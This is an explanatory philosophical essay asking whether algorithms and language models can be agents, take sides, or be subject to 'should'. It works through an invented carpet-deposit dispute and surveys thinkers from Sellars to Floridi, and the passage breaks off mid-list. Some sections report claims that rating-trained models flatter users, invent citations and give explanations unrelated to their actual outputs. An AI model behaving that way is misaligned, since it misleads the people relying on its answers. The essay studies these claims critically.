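# Can an algorithm that does not understand right and wrong be an agent that takes sides?

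## What is in dispute when people say an algorithm cannot take sides?

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer can carry out step by step. Algorithms screen job applications, choose the items in a newsfeed and estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. People now also put questions to language models, which are neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers). Engineers train these models on text to predict what comes next, then usually train them further to answer and act as the maker wants. Many of the questions people ask them involve two parties, such as a landlord and a tenant or two governments. When someone complains that a program favoured one party, a common reply is that the complaint makes no sense, because a program is a tool and tools have no opinions.

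Rocko Graziano, who teaches data science and machine learning at the University of Maine at Augusta, gave a typical version of the claim in his *Kennebec Journal* column, *AI has the morality of a hammer*. He assumes that a hammer has no sense of morals and blames bad results on the people who make and use the tool. One of his examples is a résumé-screening program that has learned from past hiring to favour men who played college sports, so he grants that the program favours somebody but denies that it has morals. L'Osservatore Romano (2025), the Vatican's newspaper, made similar claims, saying that the name "artificial intelligence" has done much to shape how people perceive AI, that AI is a tool that performs tasks without thinking, and that it cannot replicate moral discernment.

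Written out in full, the everyday argument has five steps:

1. The system does not understand right and wrong.
2. So it is not an agent, that is, something that acts, as opposed to something to which events merely happen.
3. So it cannot take sides.
4. So "should" does not apply to it.
5. So "intelligence" is the wrong word for it.

Speakers rarely set out all five, and many people accept some and reject others. In *The dangers of AI*, a columnist for the Jewish news service JNS calls AI a tool that cannot "plot", then warns that it may report one side of the dispute over Israel as the truth because that side prevails on the web. Pope Leo XIV denies that AI systems judge good and evil, yet he also writes in the *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026) that technology is never neutral, since it takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate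 and use it. These writers may be wrong, but they aren't obviously contradicting themselves, because each "so" in the list depends on an unstated premise.

### A spreadsheet that divides a deposit

An invented case makes the steps easier to test. A landlord lays a carpet that costs 800 dollars and should last eight years. After four years the tenant ruins it and moves out. A letting agency then uses a spreadsheet to work out how much of the deposit the landlord may keep. The deposit would cover any amount the agency arrives at, and nobody disputes the facts.

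One cell of the spreadsheet calculates the charge for the carpet. If the formula is full replacement, the tenant pays 800 dollars. If it is remaining value, the tenant pays the price multiplied by the remaining share of the carpet's life, which is 800 × (8 − 4) / 8 = 400 dollars. The choice of formula therefore shifts 400 dollars from one party to the other. The difference between the two charges grows by 100 dollars with each year of the carpet's age.

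| Age of the carpet | Full replacement | Remaining value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 4 years | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| 8 years | 800 | 0 | 800 |

Neither formula contains an arithmetical mistake, so the agency can't choose between them by checking the sums. The landlord can point out that shops do not sell half-worn carpets and that he has to pay 800 dollars today. The tenant can answer that the landlord would have had to pay that in four years anyway, and that full replacement gives him a new carpet for a half-used one. The spreadsheet has no view on this, though whoever typed the formula may have had one, or may have copied a template without noticing that there was a choice.

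### Written rules and learned behaviour

A person wrote the rule in the spreadsheet, and anyone who opens the cell can read it. Most current AI systems have no such rule. They rely on statistical inference rather than logical deduction, according to *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on artificial intelligence. *Riddles automatons in the court*, a New Indian Express commentary on the use of language models in courts, describes their functioning as "learned rather than specified".

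In outline, a language model starts as a very large set of random numbers. Engineers run text through it, and at each point the model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers so that the word that did come next would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual word, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 10 percent and about 0.7 for 50 percent. Over an enormous quantity of text the penalties fall, and the model becomes good at continuing almost anything. If most of the text about ruined carpets assumes that the tenant pays for a new one, the model will tend to continue that way, even though nobody has written a policy on carpets.

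Makers then commonly tune the model on human ratings. People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model learns from these marks to score any answer, and further training shifts the first model towards answers that score well. If raters think remaining value is fairer and mark accordingly, they can push the model towards the 400-dollar answer in disputes they never saw. Some makers also write down the character they want the model to have. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a long "constitution" for them, and Prindle Institute's *Three Moral Puzzles in Claude’s Constitution* quotes from it Anthropic's aspiration that Claude be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". The document states what the company wants, but it cannot show whether training achieves it.

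Engineers use "AI agent" to mean a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and a task. The model produces a request, for instance to open the lease. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the loop continues until the task is finished. A language model on its own answers a question about the carpet with a paragraph containing a figure, whereas an AI agent with access to the agency's files and bank account could look up the price, pick a formula and transfer the money. This difference matters a good deal in practice, but a system can be an agent in the engineers' sense without it being settled whether it is one in the philosophical sense.

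### From "does not understand" to "is not an agent"

The claim that a system does not understand right and wrong is often made alongside several others. Pope Leo XIV, in *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, a newspaper extract from his encyclical, writes that artificial intelligences do not undergo experiences, do not feel joy or pain and have no moral conscience. Philosophers have separate terms for what he denies. To undergo experiences is to have phenomenal consciousness, which means there is something it is like to be in a given state, such as pain. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A creature that saw colours but never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious without being sentient. Moral understanding, which differs from both, is a grasp of why something is right or wrong, beyond knowing or stating that it is.

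Evidence about one of these is not necessarily evidence about another. Strain (2026), in *AI's promise must not come at the cost of human dignity*, reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation about internal states in AI models that "functionally mirror" joy and fear. Strain replies that the burden of proof lies with those who believe that AI has emotions. Olah's wording concerns what the states do inside the model, and a state could function as fear does without anyone feeling afraid. Even real fear would not show that a model understands right and wrong, since a mouse is presumably afraid of a cat and has no ethics.

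A system with no moral understanding may still be an agent. On most views, the lack rules out only *moral* agency, which is the ability to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what one does. (A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A newborn child is a moral patient but not a moral agent.) Paragraph 39 of the Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova* reserves *moral* agency for the human being, who exercises freedom in decisions and accepts their consequences. A dog that takes a sandwich from the table does something, even though it doesn't understand property. Anyone who denies that a program acts at all has to say what acting requires besides moral understanding, or argue that nothing acts without it.

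James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006). His scheme is often used to sort machines by their relation to ethics, and he explained it again for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

| Kind | What it takes | An example from Moor | In the deposit case (invented) |
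|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its operation has good or bad consequences, intended or not | A watch that helps its owner to be on time | The spreadsheet, with either formula |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its design includes ethical considerations, typically safety or security | A cash machine that checks funds and pays out the right amount | A spreadsheet that rejects any charge above the carpet's price |
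| Explicit ethical agent | It processes ethical information about varied situations and resolves conflicts between principles | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act | A program that weighs the landlord's outlay against the wear and gives reasons for a figure |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something) | A normal adult human | A human arbitrator |

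The weakest category is very wide. Moor includes in it an imaginary program that compares dates by the last two digits of the year. The program never changes, but its effects are good until 2000 and bad afterwards, because it then mistakes later dates for earlier ones. Moor also allows for built-in vice: a virus can make a home computer send spam, which makes it an implicit *unethical* agent. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor added that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and that an explicit agent need only have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them.

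Moor thought research should aim at explicit ethical agents, and he did not think they needed consciousness. A chess computer plays well without it because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well, and Moor asked why ethics should be different. One reason to doubt the comparison is that the rules of chess define winning, so observers can judge the moves without asking how the machine arrived at them. The agency has no such rule for deciding whether 800 or 400 dollars was the right charge. Moor's partial answer was to ask the machine for its justifications and compare them with those of good human judges.

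Another objection is to the word "agent" in all four labels. In *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, Wandmacher (2016) argues that Moor failed to refute the view that only full ethical agents are agents at all, and that the "weaker" kinds are in fact not agents. He thus gives reasons for the everyday argument's step from "no moral understanding" to "no agent". Moor's table of kinds cannot answer this objection, since calling a watch an ethical impact agent means only that the watch has effects people care about. The dispute is over whether agency comes in degrees, and Moor's list presupposes that it does by calling everything from watches to people agents.

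### From "is not an agent" to "is not intelligent"

Even if Wandmacher is right that neither the spreadsheet nor any present AI system is an agent, the tenant is still 400 dollars worse off under one formula than under the other. Per Axbom makes the same point in *If a hammer was like AI* (2023) with a touchless soap dispenser that does not react to dark skin. He says the dispenser has no mind of its own, yet the manufacturer built it in a way that fails some people and serves others. He accepts calling AI a tool but objects to the phrase "just a tool", in which "just" serves to shed accountability. A spreadsheet can take sides if the phrase means producing results that favour one party, but not if it means being committed to that party. An argument that relies on the second meaning must then show that people were complaining about commitment. The neutrality thesis, which says that technology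 carries no values of its own and that only its uses can be good or bad, is a separate claim. Lim's *Discerning the difference* counts it among the canned lines of panel discussions and dinner parties.

The conclusion that "should" doesn't apply to an algorithm looks weaker still, because people use the word for things that are plainly not agents. They say, for example, that a cash machine should pay out the amount on the screen. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, uses "should" in the same way in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). He proposes that a machine answering a political question should produce an answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. People can dispute that standard without first deciding whether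 the machine could understand it. Anyone who thinks "should" is out of place here has to explain what the word means, and why that makes Stray's proposal either nonsense or really addressed only to the engineers.

People who object to the word "intelligence" usually have a reason unrelated to the earlier steps. According to Catholic Review, the Vatican holds that human intelligence involves openness to ultimate questions and an orientation toward the true and the good, so acquiring facts and performing tasks do not amount to it. This is a claim about what intelligence is, and it would need defending even if everyone agreed that programs take sides. Nor does doing what it should make a device intelligent. A thermostat should switch the heating on at the temperature its owner has set, and nobody calls it intelligent for that. Pope Leo XIV grants that AI systems often surpass human intelligence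 in speed and computational capacity, but he insists that what they do is different from human thought.

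## What does "should" mean when it is said of a hammer, a spreadsheet or an AI system?

People say "should" of mindless things in several senses. "The kettle should boil in three minutes" is a prediction, and if the kettle takes five, the speaker was wrong but the kettle may be fine. "A hammer should not shatter when it hits a nail" is about function, and if the hammer shatters, it is faulty, even if everyone expected it to shatter. A builder can therefore say without contradiction that a cheap hammer should break within the week, as a prediction, and that it shouldn't, as a claim about its function.

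Two further uses of "should" have technical names. An ought-to-be is a standard for how a thing or state of affairs should be, which the thing need not understand, as in "the path to the beach should be wide enough for a wheelchair". An ought-to-do is a requirement addressed to an agent that can recognise it and act on it, as in "the council should widen the path". Philosophers mostly write "ought" where other people say "should", and the slight difference in strength doesn't affect the argument. Functional standards are arguably ought-to-be's that come from what a thing is for. It still helps to distinguish them from other ought-to-be's, because a thing can work perfectly and not produce what it should. If remaining value is the fair measure of the tenant's debt, a deposit spreadsheet that uses the full-replacement formula works properly but charges the wrong amount.

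| Use of "should" | Said of the deposit spreadsheet | Said of a language model asked about the carpet |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | With the remaining-value formula, the cell should show 400 | It has opened every answer so far with a summary, so it should do so again |
| Function | It should multiply correctly | It should answer the question that the user put |
| Ought-to-be | The charge should be fair to both parties | The answer should mention that there are two ways to work out the charge |
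| Ought-to-do | The agency should check the formula before it bills anyone | The agency should read the answer before relying on it; whether any such requirement falls on the model is disputed |

The everyday claim that "should" does not apply to an algorithm is therefore false when "should" expresses a prediction, a function or an ought-to-be. It could still be true when "should" expresses an ought-to-do. Someone who makes the claim may well mean only that no requirement is ever addressed to the algorithm itself, which is a serious position but a much narrower one than the claim as worded.

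### Sellars and the clock chimes

The terms "ought-to-be" and "ought-to-do" come from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who explained them in *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969). His example is that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. Chimes have no understanding of quarter hours, but they are wrong if they strike at ten past three. Sellars added that an ought-to-be implies an ought-to-do, so other things being equal, and where possible, someone ought to make the chimes strike on the quarter hour. He also called ought-to-bes "rules of criticism" and ought-to-dos "rules of action". Chrisman's *Ought to Believe* (2008) describes the two as logically distinct but connected.

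The standard for the clock is more than shorthand for an instruction to its keeper, because a passer-by can hear that the chimes are wrong without knowing whether the clock has a keeper. The chimes can also be wrong when nobody has broken a rule, for example if a spring broke overnight after the keeper had done everything that anyone could ask. Similarly, the tenant can show that the deposit charge is unfair before finding out who typed the formula, and that person may turn out to be blameless. A sceptic who thinks the standard is only an instruction would still be right that it depends on people's purposes, since nobody could fault a clock that an artist had built to chime at random. Who has to act on an ought-to-be is a separate question, and it can be hard to settle.

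Sellars wanted the distinction mainly for language, and Giromini (2023), in *Deberes de ser*, observes that it still comes up mostly in discussions of linguistic rules. *Some Reflections on Language Games*, an earlier paper by Sellars, raises a problem for the plausible idea that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. A learner has to grasp a rule before obeying it, and a rule is itself a sentence in some language, so the learner would need one language to learn another, and so on without end.

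Sellars answered that learners at first only conform to rules, without understanding them. A parent thinks that a child ought to say "red" when looking at red things in daylight, and acts on this by praising and correcting. Sellars called this kind of rule an "ought-to-be". It describes how the child should respond, but the parent has the "ought-to-do", the responsibility to bring that response about. The child becomes a full member of the linguistic community only later, after grasping the rule and becoming able to correct other people. Sellars compared the early stage to the dance of a bee, which makes its turns because they belong to a pattern favoured by natural selection, without having the pattern in mind.

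The people who rate a language model's answers are in roughly the parent's position, since the ought-to-do applies to them whether or not the model grasps anything. But on Sellars's account, other people also shape children's responses before the children grasp any rules, so the fact that training produced a system's behaviour can't by itself show that the system will never grasp one. We would need another kind of evidence to tell whether any model already does.

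### Good for a thing of its kind

The functional "should" is closely related to the word "good". Peter Geach, a British philosopher, argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" works like "big" and not like "red". A red book is both red and a book, and someone who can't tell that it is a book can still see its colour. But a big flea is big only for a flea, since every flea is a small animal. Geach thought that, in the same way, nothing is simply good. A thing is a good hammer or a good arbitrator, and what counts as good depends on the noun.

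In *Normativity* (2008), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that some kinds of thing, such as toasters but not pebbles, set a standard for their members, because knowing what a toaster is involves knowing roughly what makes one good. She explained "ought" in terms of defects. A toaster ought to toast bread because one that fails to is a defective toaster. On this view, it isn't mysterious to say that an appliance ought to do something.

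The view is harder to apply when people disagree about what kind of thing something is. A landlord might buy the spreadsheet as a tool for recovering costs, in which case it is better the more it lawfully recovers. The same file, used as a tool for settling disputes between landlords and tenants, should not favour the landlord at all. The problem is worse with language models, because the same system belongs to several kinds at once. If it continues a bigoted pamphlet with more bigotry, it is doing well as a text predictor but badly as an assistant. So "it only does what it is designed to do" answers a complaint only if the two sides already agree about what the thing is supposed to be.

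### Oughts that belong to nobody, and "ought implies can"

In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), the Oxford philosopher John Broome distinguishes oughts that somebody owns from oughts that nobody owns. "Life ought to be fair", for example, puts no requirement on life. The subject of the sentence need not be the owner of the ought. A judge who says that a thief ought to get a severe punishment does not mean that the thief ought to seek one.

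The spreadsheet is the grammatical subject of "The spreadsheet should charge 400 dollars," but there is no reason to think it has an obligation. "The model should tell the tenant about both formulas" has the same form. It may mean that the model has an obligation, that its maker does, or only that the answer ought to include both formulas. We can't tell which from the sentence alone, and the same ambiguity arises when a company publishes a list of things its model should do.

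Many philosophers also accept the principle that "ought" implies "can". A bystander who can't swim, for example, has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. But the principle applies only to duties that someone has. A stopped clock ought to strike on the quarter hour even though it can't, because this "ought" doesn't give the clock a duty. So even if a program can't do anything except run as it does, the principle doesn't show that there is nothing it ought to do.

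Human belief is a better test because its subject is a person. Chrisman points out that no reward, however large, would enable anyone simply to decide to believe that the United States is still a British colony. In that respect, forming a belief is more like digesting food than raising an arm. Yet it seems plainly true that people ought to believe some things, such as that they are reading when they are. He concludes that an "ought" can be true of someone who has no direct voluntary control over meeting it, and he counts oughts about belief among the rules of criticism.

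Some of the philosophers he answers, among them Matthias Steup, say instead that beliefs are free in their own way, because they respond to evidence. On either view, criticism of a belief can be fitting even if the believer could not choose it at will. An algorithm's inability to choose its output is therefore a weak ground for withholding "should". An inability to respond to reasons, if it has one, would be a stronger ground, at least for ought-to-do's. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, lists responsiveness to moral reasons among the capacities that moral agency requires.

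### Conforming, following a rule and acting on a reason

Suppose the agency has settled on remaining value. A tenant ruins a four-year-old carpet, but the landlord had already signed a contract to replace it with floorboards the following week. The spreadsheet shows 400 dollars, which conforms to the rule. A clerk who follows the agency's manual looks up the rule, enters the price and the age, and also arrives at 400. If a colleague had entered the wrong age, the clerk could point to the manual and correct the mistake. An arbitrator who uses remaining value because tenants should pay for what landlords lose would question that figure, because this landlord has lost one week of a carpet that loses 100 dollars of value a year, or about two dollars.

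All three agree in ordinary cases, so those cases can't show which relation to the norm applies. Unusual cases are more informative but not conclusive. A programmer could add a cell for planned renovations, and the spreadsheet would then give the same answer as the arbitrator, but no one would suppose it understood why the renovations matter.

A language model is harder to classify. It can state the rule, apply it and explain why the floorboards matter, and a clerk who did the same would usually get credit for acting on a reason. But the model's explanation may play no part in producing the figure. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* distinguishes skill at working out which actions one's reasons support from the disposition to take those actions, and notes that either can occur without the other. A model might therefore explain very well why the floorboards matter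 and still deduct 400 dollars when running as an AI agent.

The philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu, whose work is the subject of the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, takes a middle position. In Kant's ethics, a maxim is the principle on which a person acts. Sanwoolu argues that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, have a functional equivalent of practical judgement and can form maxims that take account of morally relevant facts, but denies that this makes them moral agents. If Sanwoolu is right, a system could do more than match patterns and still be unable to act for moral reasons.

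Even what it takes to follow a rule, rather than just conform to it, is disputed. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to claim that a machine can produce sums that fit the rule of addition without following it. On this view, following a rule requires belonging to a practice in which other people can challenge you, correct you and ask you for justification. The clerk qualifies because colleagues can say "you misread the manual" and expect an answer. Someone who thinks that following a rule takes only an internal representation that guides the result may have to say that the spreadsheet follows its formula.

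### Internet standards, the Model Spec and Claude's constitution

Engineers have used "should" about software in a strict sense for decades. Scott Bradner's RFC 2119, written in 1997, defines the requirement words used in internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement and MAY marks an option. SHOULD means there may be valid reasons to depart from the requirement in particular circumstances, but "the full implications must be understood and carefully weighed" first. RFC 8174, which updated the definitions in 2017, limits these meanings to words in capital letters.

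Under the 2008 standard for sending mail, a server SHOULD wait at least 30 minutes after a failed delivery before trying again. A programmer who wants it to wait only 10 minutes has to think about how that would affect other people's servers. The rule describes how the server ought to behave, but whoever writes its software has to weigh the implications, because the server can't. Sellars's clock and its keeper are related in the same way, and nobody finds this use of "should" puzzling in a technical standard.

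OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company's models are supposed to behave, often in terms of what "the assistant should" do. When OpenAI published the first draft in May 2024, it planned to use the text like a product specification, to guide researchers and the people who rate answers. It also planned to explore whether models could learn from the text directly. Later that year, *Deliberative Alignment* described such a method, in which OpenAI researchers trained models on the text of safety specifications and taught them to reason about it before answering. In the December 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, the overview is mainly for human readers, and the rest consists of instructions to the model. Under that version, OpenAI's rules override developers' instructions, which override users' requests.

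Anthropic went further in the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, which it wrote primarily for Claude to read. The company generally prefers explaining its reasons to laying down rules, because it expects a model that understands the reasons to cope better with situations the rules don't cover. The exceptions are a short list of "hard constraints", such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic wants Claude to treat these as limits on the acceptable options and not to weigh them against other considerations.

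One way to tell whether such texts specify a product or address a reader is to ask what would be lost if the system could not process them. Nothing would be lost with RFC 2119, because no server reads it. The *Model Spec* could still guide the raters, as in 2024. Much of the constitution would become pointless, including the passages in which Anthropic explains itself to Claude or admits that it may be mistaken. In the plain sense, then, the constitution addresses a reader, and so do most sections of the *Model Spec*.

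The constitution gives Claude reasons, but that doesn't show that Claude takes them as reasons. Anthropic also uses the document to produce training material, including example conversations and rankings of answers. An engineer who thought of Claude purely as a product might still include explanations because they improved its behaviour in new cases. Anthropic grants that training on the constitution shapes Claude's endorsement of it, and so does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. Parents explain things to toddlers who can't yet follow, partly so that one day they will. AI developers may be doing something similar, or they may only be using explanations to adjust a machine's behaviour, and the texts they write are compatible with both.

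### Can a norm govern a system that optimisation produced?

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that no amount of explanation can help, because language models trained on human ratings are the wrong kind of system. Sarma first distinguishes rules from norms. A programmer can use a filter to enforce a rule such as "Do not output X", but no finite list of forbidden outputs captures a norm such as "Do not assert anything without sufficient evidence". A recording and a witness may both produce the sentence "The defendant was at the scene", but people can only check the recording for accuracy, while the witness has obligations to keep or break.

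On this account, being governed by a norm requires two capacities. The first, which Sarma calls incommensurability, is treating some boundaries as ones that no gain can justify crossing. The second, "apophatic responsiveness", is stopping when such a boundary is under threat, even if going on would score better. The signal to stop has to come from outside the system's reasoning, as pain makes a hand leave a hot stove. A system that had to work out whether its own reasoning was failing would be relying on the reasoning in doubt, and would need a second monitor to check the first, then a third to check the second, and so on.

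Training on ratings appears to exclude both capacities. A reward model scores every answer with one number, which puts accuracy, politeness and safety on a single scale. In Sarma's illustration, accuracy is worth 100 points, and the system gives it up as soon as pleasing the user is worth 101. The system also cannot stop, since it always moves to the best-scoring option and a refusal is just another option. If so, one should expect flattery, invented citations and explanations unrelated to how the answer arose, and better training will not remove them.

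The illustration depends on its numbers. If pleasing the user can never earn more than 50 points, a penalty of 100 for inaccuracy always outweighs it, and the system never trades accuracy away. In general, a boundary holds if the penalty for crossing it is larger than everything else together could add. Sarma rejects infinite penalties as unstable, but a finite one is enough wherever the other gains have a ceiling. Such a system may still only be weighing, as a critic could reply, but it behaves as if the boundary were absolute. The worry is stronger in practice, because engineers do not know the ceilings and learned scores can be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

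A more serious difficulty is that the reward belongs to training, and the finished model computes none when a tenant asks about a carpet. Software picks each word from the model's probabilities, often with some randomness. Sarma makes the same kind of distinction for human beings. Evolution selected brains that helped their owners reproduce, but the mechanisms it produced run by their own logic and do not maximise reproduction from moment to moment, so a person can stop. A trained network might also contain mechanisms with their own logic, though the mathematics of training neither guarantees this nor rules it out.

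A real accident also counts against Sarma's autopilot example. Sarma imagines an aircraft in a storm with contradictory instruments, where the autopilot carries on and the human pilot senses that something is wrong and overrides it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, and everyone on board died. Disconnecting doesn't make an autopilot a moral agent. But the autopilot does interrupt itself when it detects a mismatch, so whatever Sarma thinks is missing must lie in the special character of the human alarm, which, by the paper's own account, nobody can confirm from outside.

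That last point also weakens the evidence. Sarma takes flattery and fabrication in models as signs that they lack the capacity, but treats people who flatter and fabricate as having the capacity and failing to use it. The behaviour therefore cannot show whether a model lacks the capacity or fails to use it without the argument about architecture, which is the part in doubt. Sarma also leaves open whether systems that combine an optimised model with other components could qualify, and many AI agents now in use are such systems.

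### Is standing something that only people can confer?

Fenoglio reaches a similar verdict on present models for different reasons. He looks at a speaker's position among other speakers and gives little weight to its internal workings. He adopts the philosopher Robert Brandom's account, in which asserting something means undertaking a commitment. Others keep track of what the speaker is committed to and entitled to claim, as players keep score in a game. Someone with normative standing can be challenged, has to answer, and bears the consequences if the answer is poor.

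Exchanges between a person and a language model lack this on one side. Fenoglio defines the imbalance by three conditions: only the human receiver enforces the standards of correctness, only humans bear commitments and accountability, and an output matters only if people take it up. If the model writes that the tenant owes 800 dollars and nobody reads it, nobody has made a claim on the tenant. If the agency adopts the figure, the agency has made the claim and must defend it. These conditions also hold for a more powerful model, though its fluency makes the imbalance easier to forget.

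This seems about right as a description of how tenancy disputes work today, but it is weak support for conclusions about what a machine could never have. If a practice confers standing, a different practice might confer it more widely, and Fenoglio explicitly leaves open whether future institutions could confer it on artificial systems. He does rule out a machine gaining standing merely by becoming more capable. That is a weaker result than "machines cannot be subject to norms", and it leaves much to decisions that people have yet to make.

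Any view on which a community confers standing also faces an old objection, that communities can be wrong about who deserves it. Societies have refused to hear the testimony of slaves and women, and most people now would say that those speakers were owed an answer all along. Fenoglio acknowledges that human practices can stabilise error and manipulation, and he doesn't claim that the resulting order is morally sound. But if a community can wrongly withhold standing, something about the speaker must make it wrong, so we have to ask again what the speaker is like.

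Fenoglio writes at one point that a model trained on ratings has not internalised the reasons behind them, because "there is nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". This is hard to reconcile with his reading of Wittgenstein, on which no fact about any isolated system settles what rule it follows. On that reading, looking inside a human being would not reveal the reasons either. If he wants to say that people have internalised reasons and models have not, he needs to explain what that involves, and an account of social position doesn't explain it.

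The two 2026 papers each deny something the other needs, so they should not be counted as independent proofs of a single conclusion. Sarma holds that a machine with the right internal alarm would be an agent, whatever anybody thought of it. Fenoglio holds that no alarm could make a machine an agent, and that an artificial system could gain standing, if at all, only through a change in human institutions. Both still leave room for criticism of what a model produces, such as a tenant's complaint that the answer should have mentioned the carpet's age. Sarma distinguishes being governed by norms from merely being evaluated against them, and wants people to evaluate every consequential output against norms. Fenoglio says that an output can be wrong even though the model has made no mistake of its own.

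## What makes something an agent rather than a tool?

Only something that can act can have an obligation to do something, so whether a program could ever have one depends partly on whether programs act at all. The same thing can be both a tool and an agent, because "tool" describes how people use it and "agent" describes what it does. The common argument that programs don't act because they are tools therefore fails. A shepherd uses a sheepdog to move sheep, but the dog still runs round the flock and heads off strays. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "agentic tool" for an artificial system that pursues goals people have specified and acts with some independence. They do not mean the term to suggest human-like intentions or moral responsibility.

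Facal (2026) notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about the word "agency", that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming they have subjectivity or much moral responsibility. Philosophers usually mean something more demanding. Wong (2025) criticizes the literature for offering ethical and practical reasons to treat artificial systems as agents while assuming without argument that artificial agency is possible.

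### Behaviour with the right causes

On the standard theory of action, which owes most to the American philosopher Donald Davidson, a movement is an action if the person's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it and make sense of it. A clerk at the letting agency acts when she clicks "send" on a bill because she wants to close the case and believes the bill will close it. If a sneeze jerks her finger onto the button, the bill still goes out, but she has not acted. The causes also have to work in the right way. Suppose she wants to send an inflated bill, and the thought makes her so nervous that her finger slips and clicks "send". Her desire caused the click, but she did not send the bill on purpose. Davidson knew of such cases, and philosophers still disagree about what "the right way" is.

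Deborah Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006) gives a version of the theory with five conditions that behaviour must meet before anyone can judge it morally as action. First, the agent has beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". Second, something outward happens, such as a movement of the body. Third, the agent's internal states cause that event. Fourth, the event has an effect. Fifth, the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. Johnson thinks that computers plausibly meet the last four, since a program's internal states can switch off a life-support machine, but that they fail the first because those states are not mental.

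*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) gives a more cautious version of the same verdict, based on the point that AI agents "are not known to have mental states as historically discussed". This is weaker than saying that they have none. Whether they have beliefs depends largely on what counts as a belief. Present systems may well have none if a belief has to be conscious, but even quite simple machines may have some if a belief can be any internal state that carries information and guides behaviour towards a goal.

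### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, approached beliefs from the observer's side. An observer could in principle predict a chess program's moves by tracing the currents in its chips or working through its code, but neither is practical during a game. It is much easier to treat the program as if it wanted to protect its queen, believed that a bishop was threatening her, and would act rationally on that desire and belief. Dennett called this the intentional stance. We can also say that a hammer wants to stay where it is, but this adds nothing to what we can already predict from its weight.

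Freire and colleagues describe the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the program is really like. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett held that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in ways the strategy predicts reliably and across a wide range. A good chess program only resembles an agent on the first view, but is a limited agent on Dennett's. It would not be a moral agent on either view, because Dennett thought that being an intentional system is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares such systems with infants and complex animals, which people also regard as having intentions but not as morally responsible.

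### Three criteria and a "mind-less morality"

Another approach leaves out mental states. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives three criteria for being an agent. A system is interactive if an input can change its state, as when a fall in temperature switches a thermostat from "off" to "on". It is autonomous if its state can also change without any input, as when a timer runs down. It is adaptable if it can change the rule that determines its next state from its present state and input. A simple thermostat is only interactive, but one that has a clock and learns to start the heating later on Sundays, because the household sleeps in, may meet all three criteria.

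Whether a system meets the criteria depends on the level of abstraction, Floridi and Sanders's term for the set of features an observer chooses to look at. The owner of the learning thermostat sees its rule change. An engineer who can see everything in its memory sees a fixed program updating stored numbers, so at this level *s* changes but *f* does not.

The same shift from agent to mechanism is possible with people. A scientist who could track every connection in the clerk's brain might find only physical states that change according to fixed laws. So if a more detailed description disqualifies the thermostat as an agent, it disqualifies the clerk too. This weakens the objection that we are treating ignorance of the mechanism as a reason to call something an agent.

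Floridi and Sanders then define a moral agent without mentioning free will, feelings or responsibility. They set a threshold on something observable, often a number. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if even one violates it. Suppose a learning program bills tenants every night, and no charge for a carpet may exceed the carpet's remaining value. The first time the program bills 800 dollars for a four-year-old carpet worth 400, it counts as evil. They present this as a "mind-less morality" that also covers animals and organisations, and they accept that it greatly enlarges the class of moral agents.

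The definition is consistent, but "evil" now means little more than breaking a standard that somebody else chose. Such a standard is an ought-to-be, and the clock that chimes at ten past three breaks one too. A critic could accept everything Floridi and Sanders claim about the billing program and still say that nobody has shown it to be a moral agent in the usual sense. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that an octopus's tentacles also meet the three criteria. Most people would say that the octopus acts and the tentacle is part of it, so the criteria may pick out parts of agents as well as agents.

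### Profiles instead of a dividing line

Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, doubt that one definition will do. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, which they updated in July 2026, list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

1. representing its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours open to it;
2. having goals, or a way of valuing outcomes, and using its resources to pursue them;
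3. expecting some behaviours to turn out better than others;
4. selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis;
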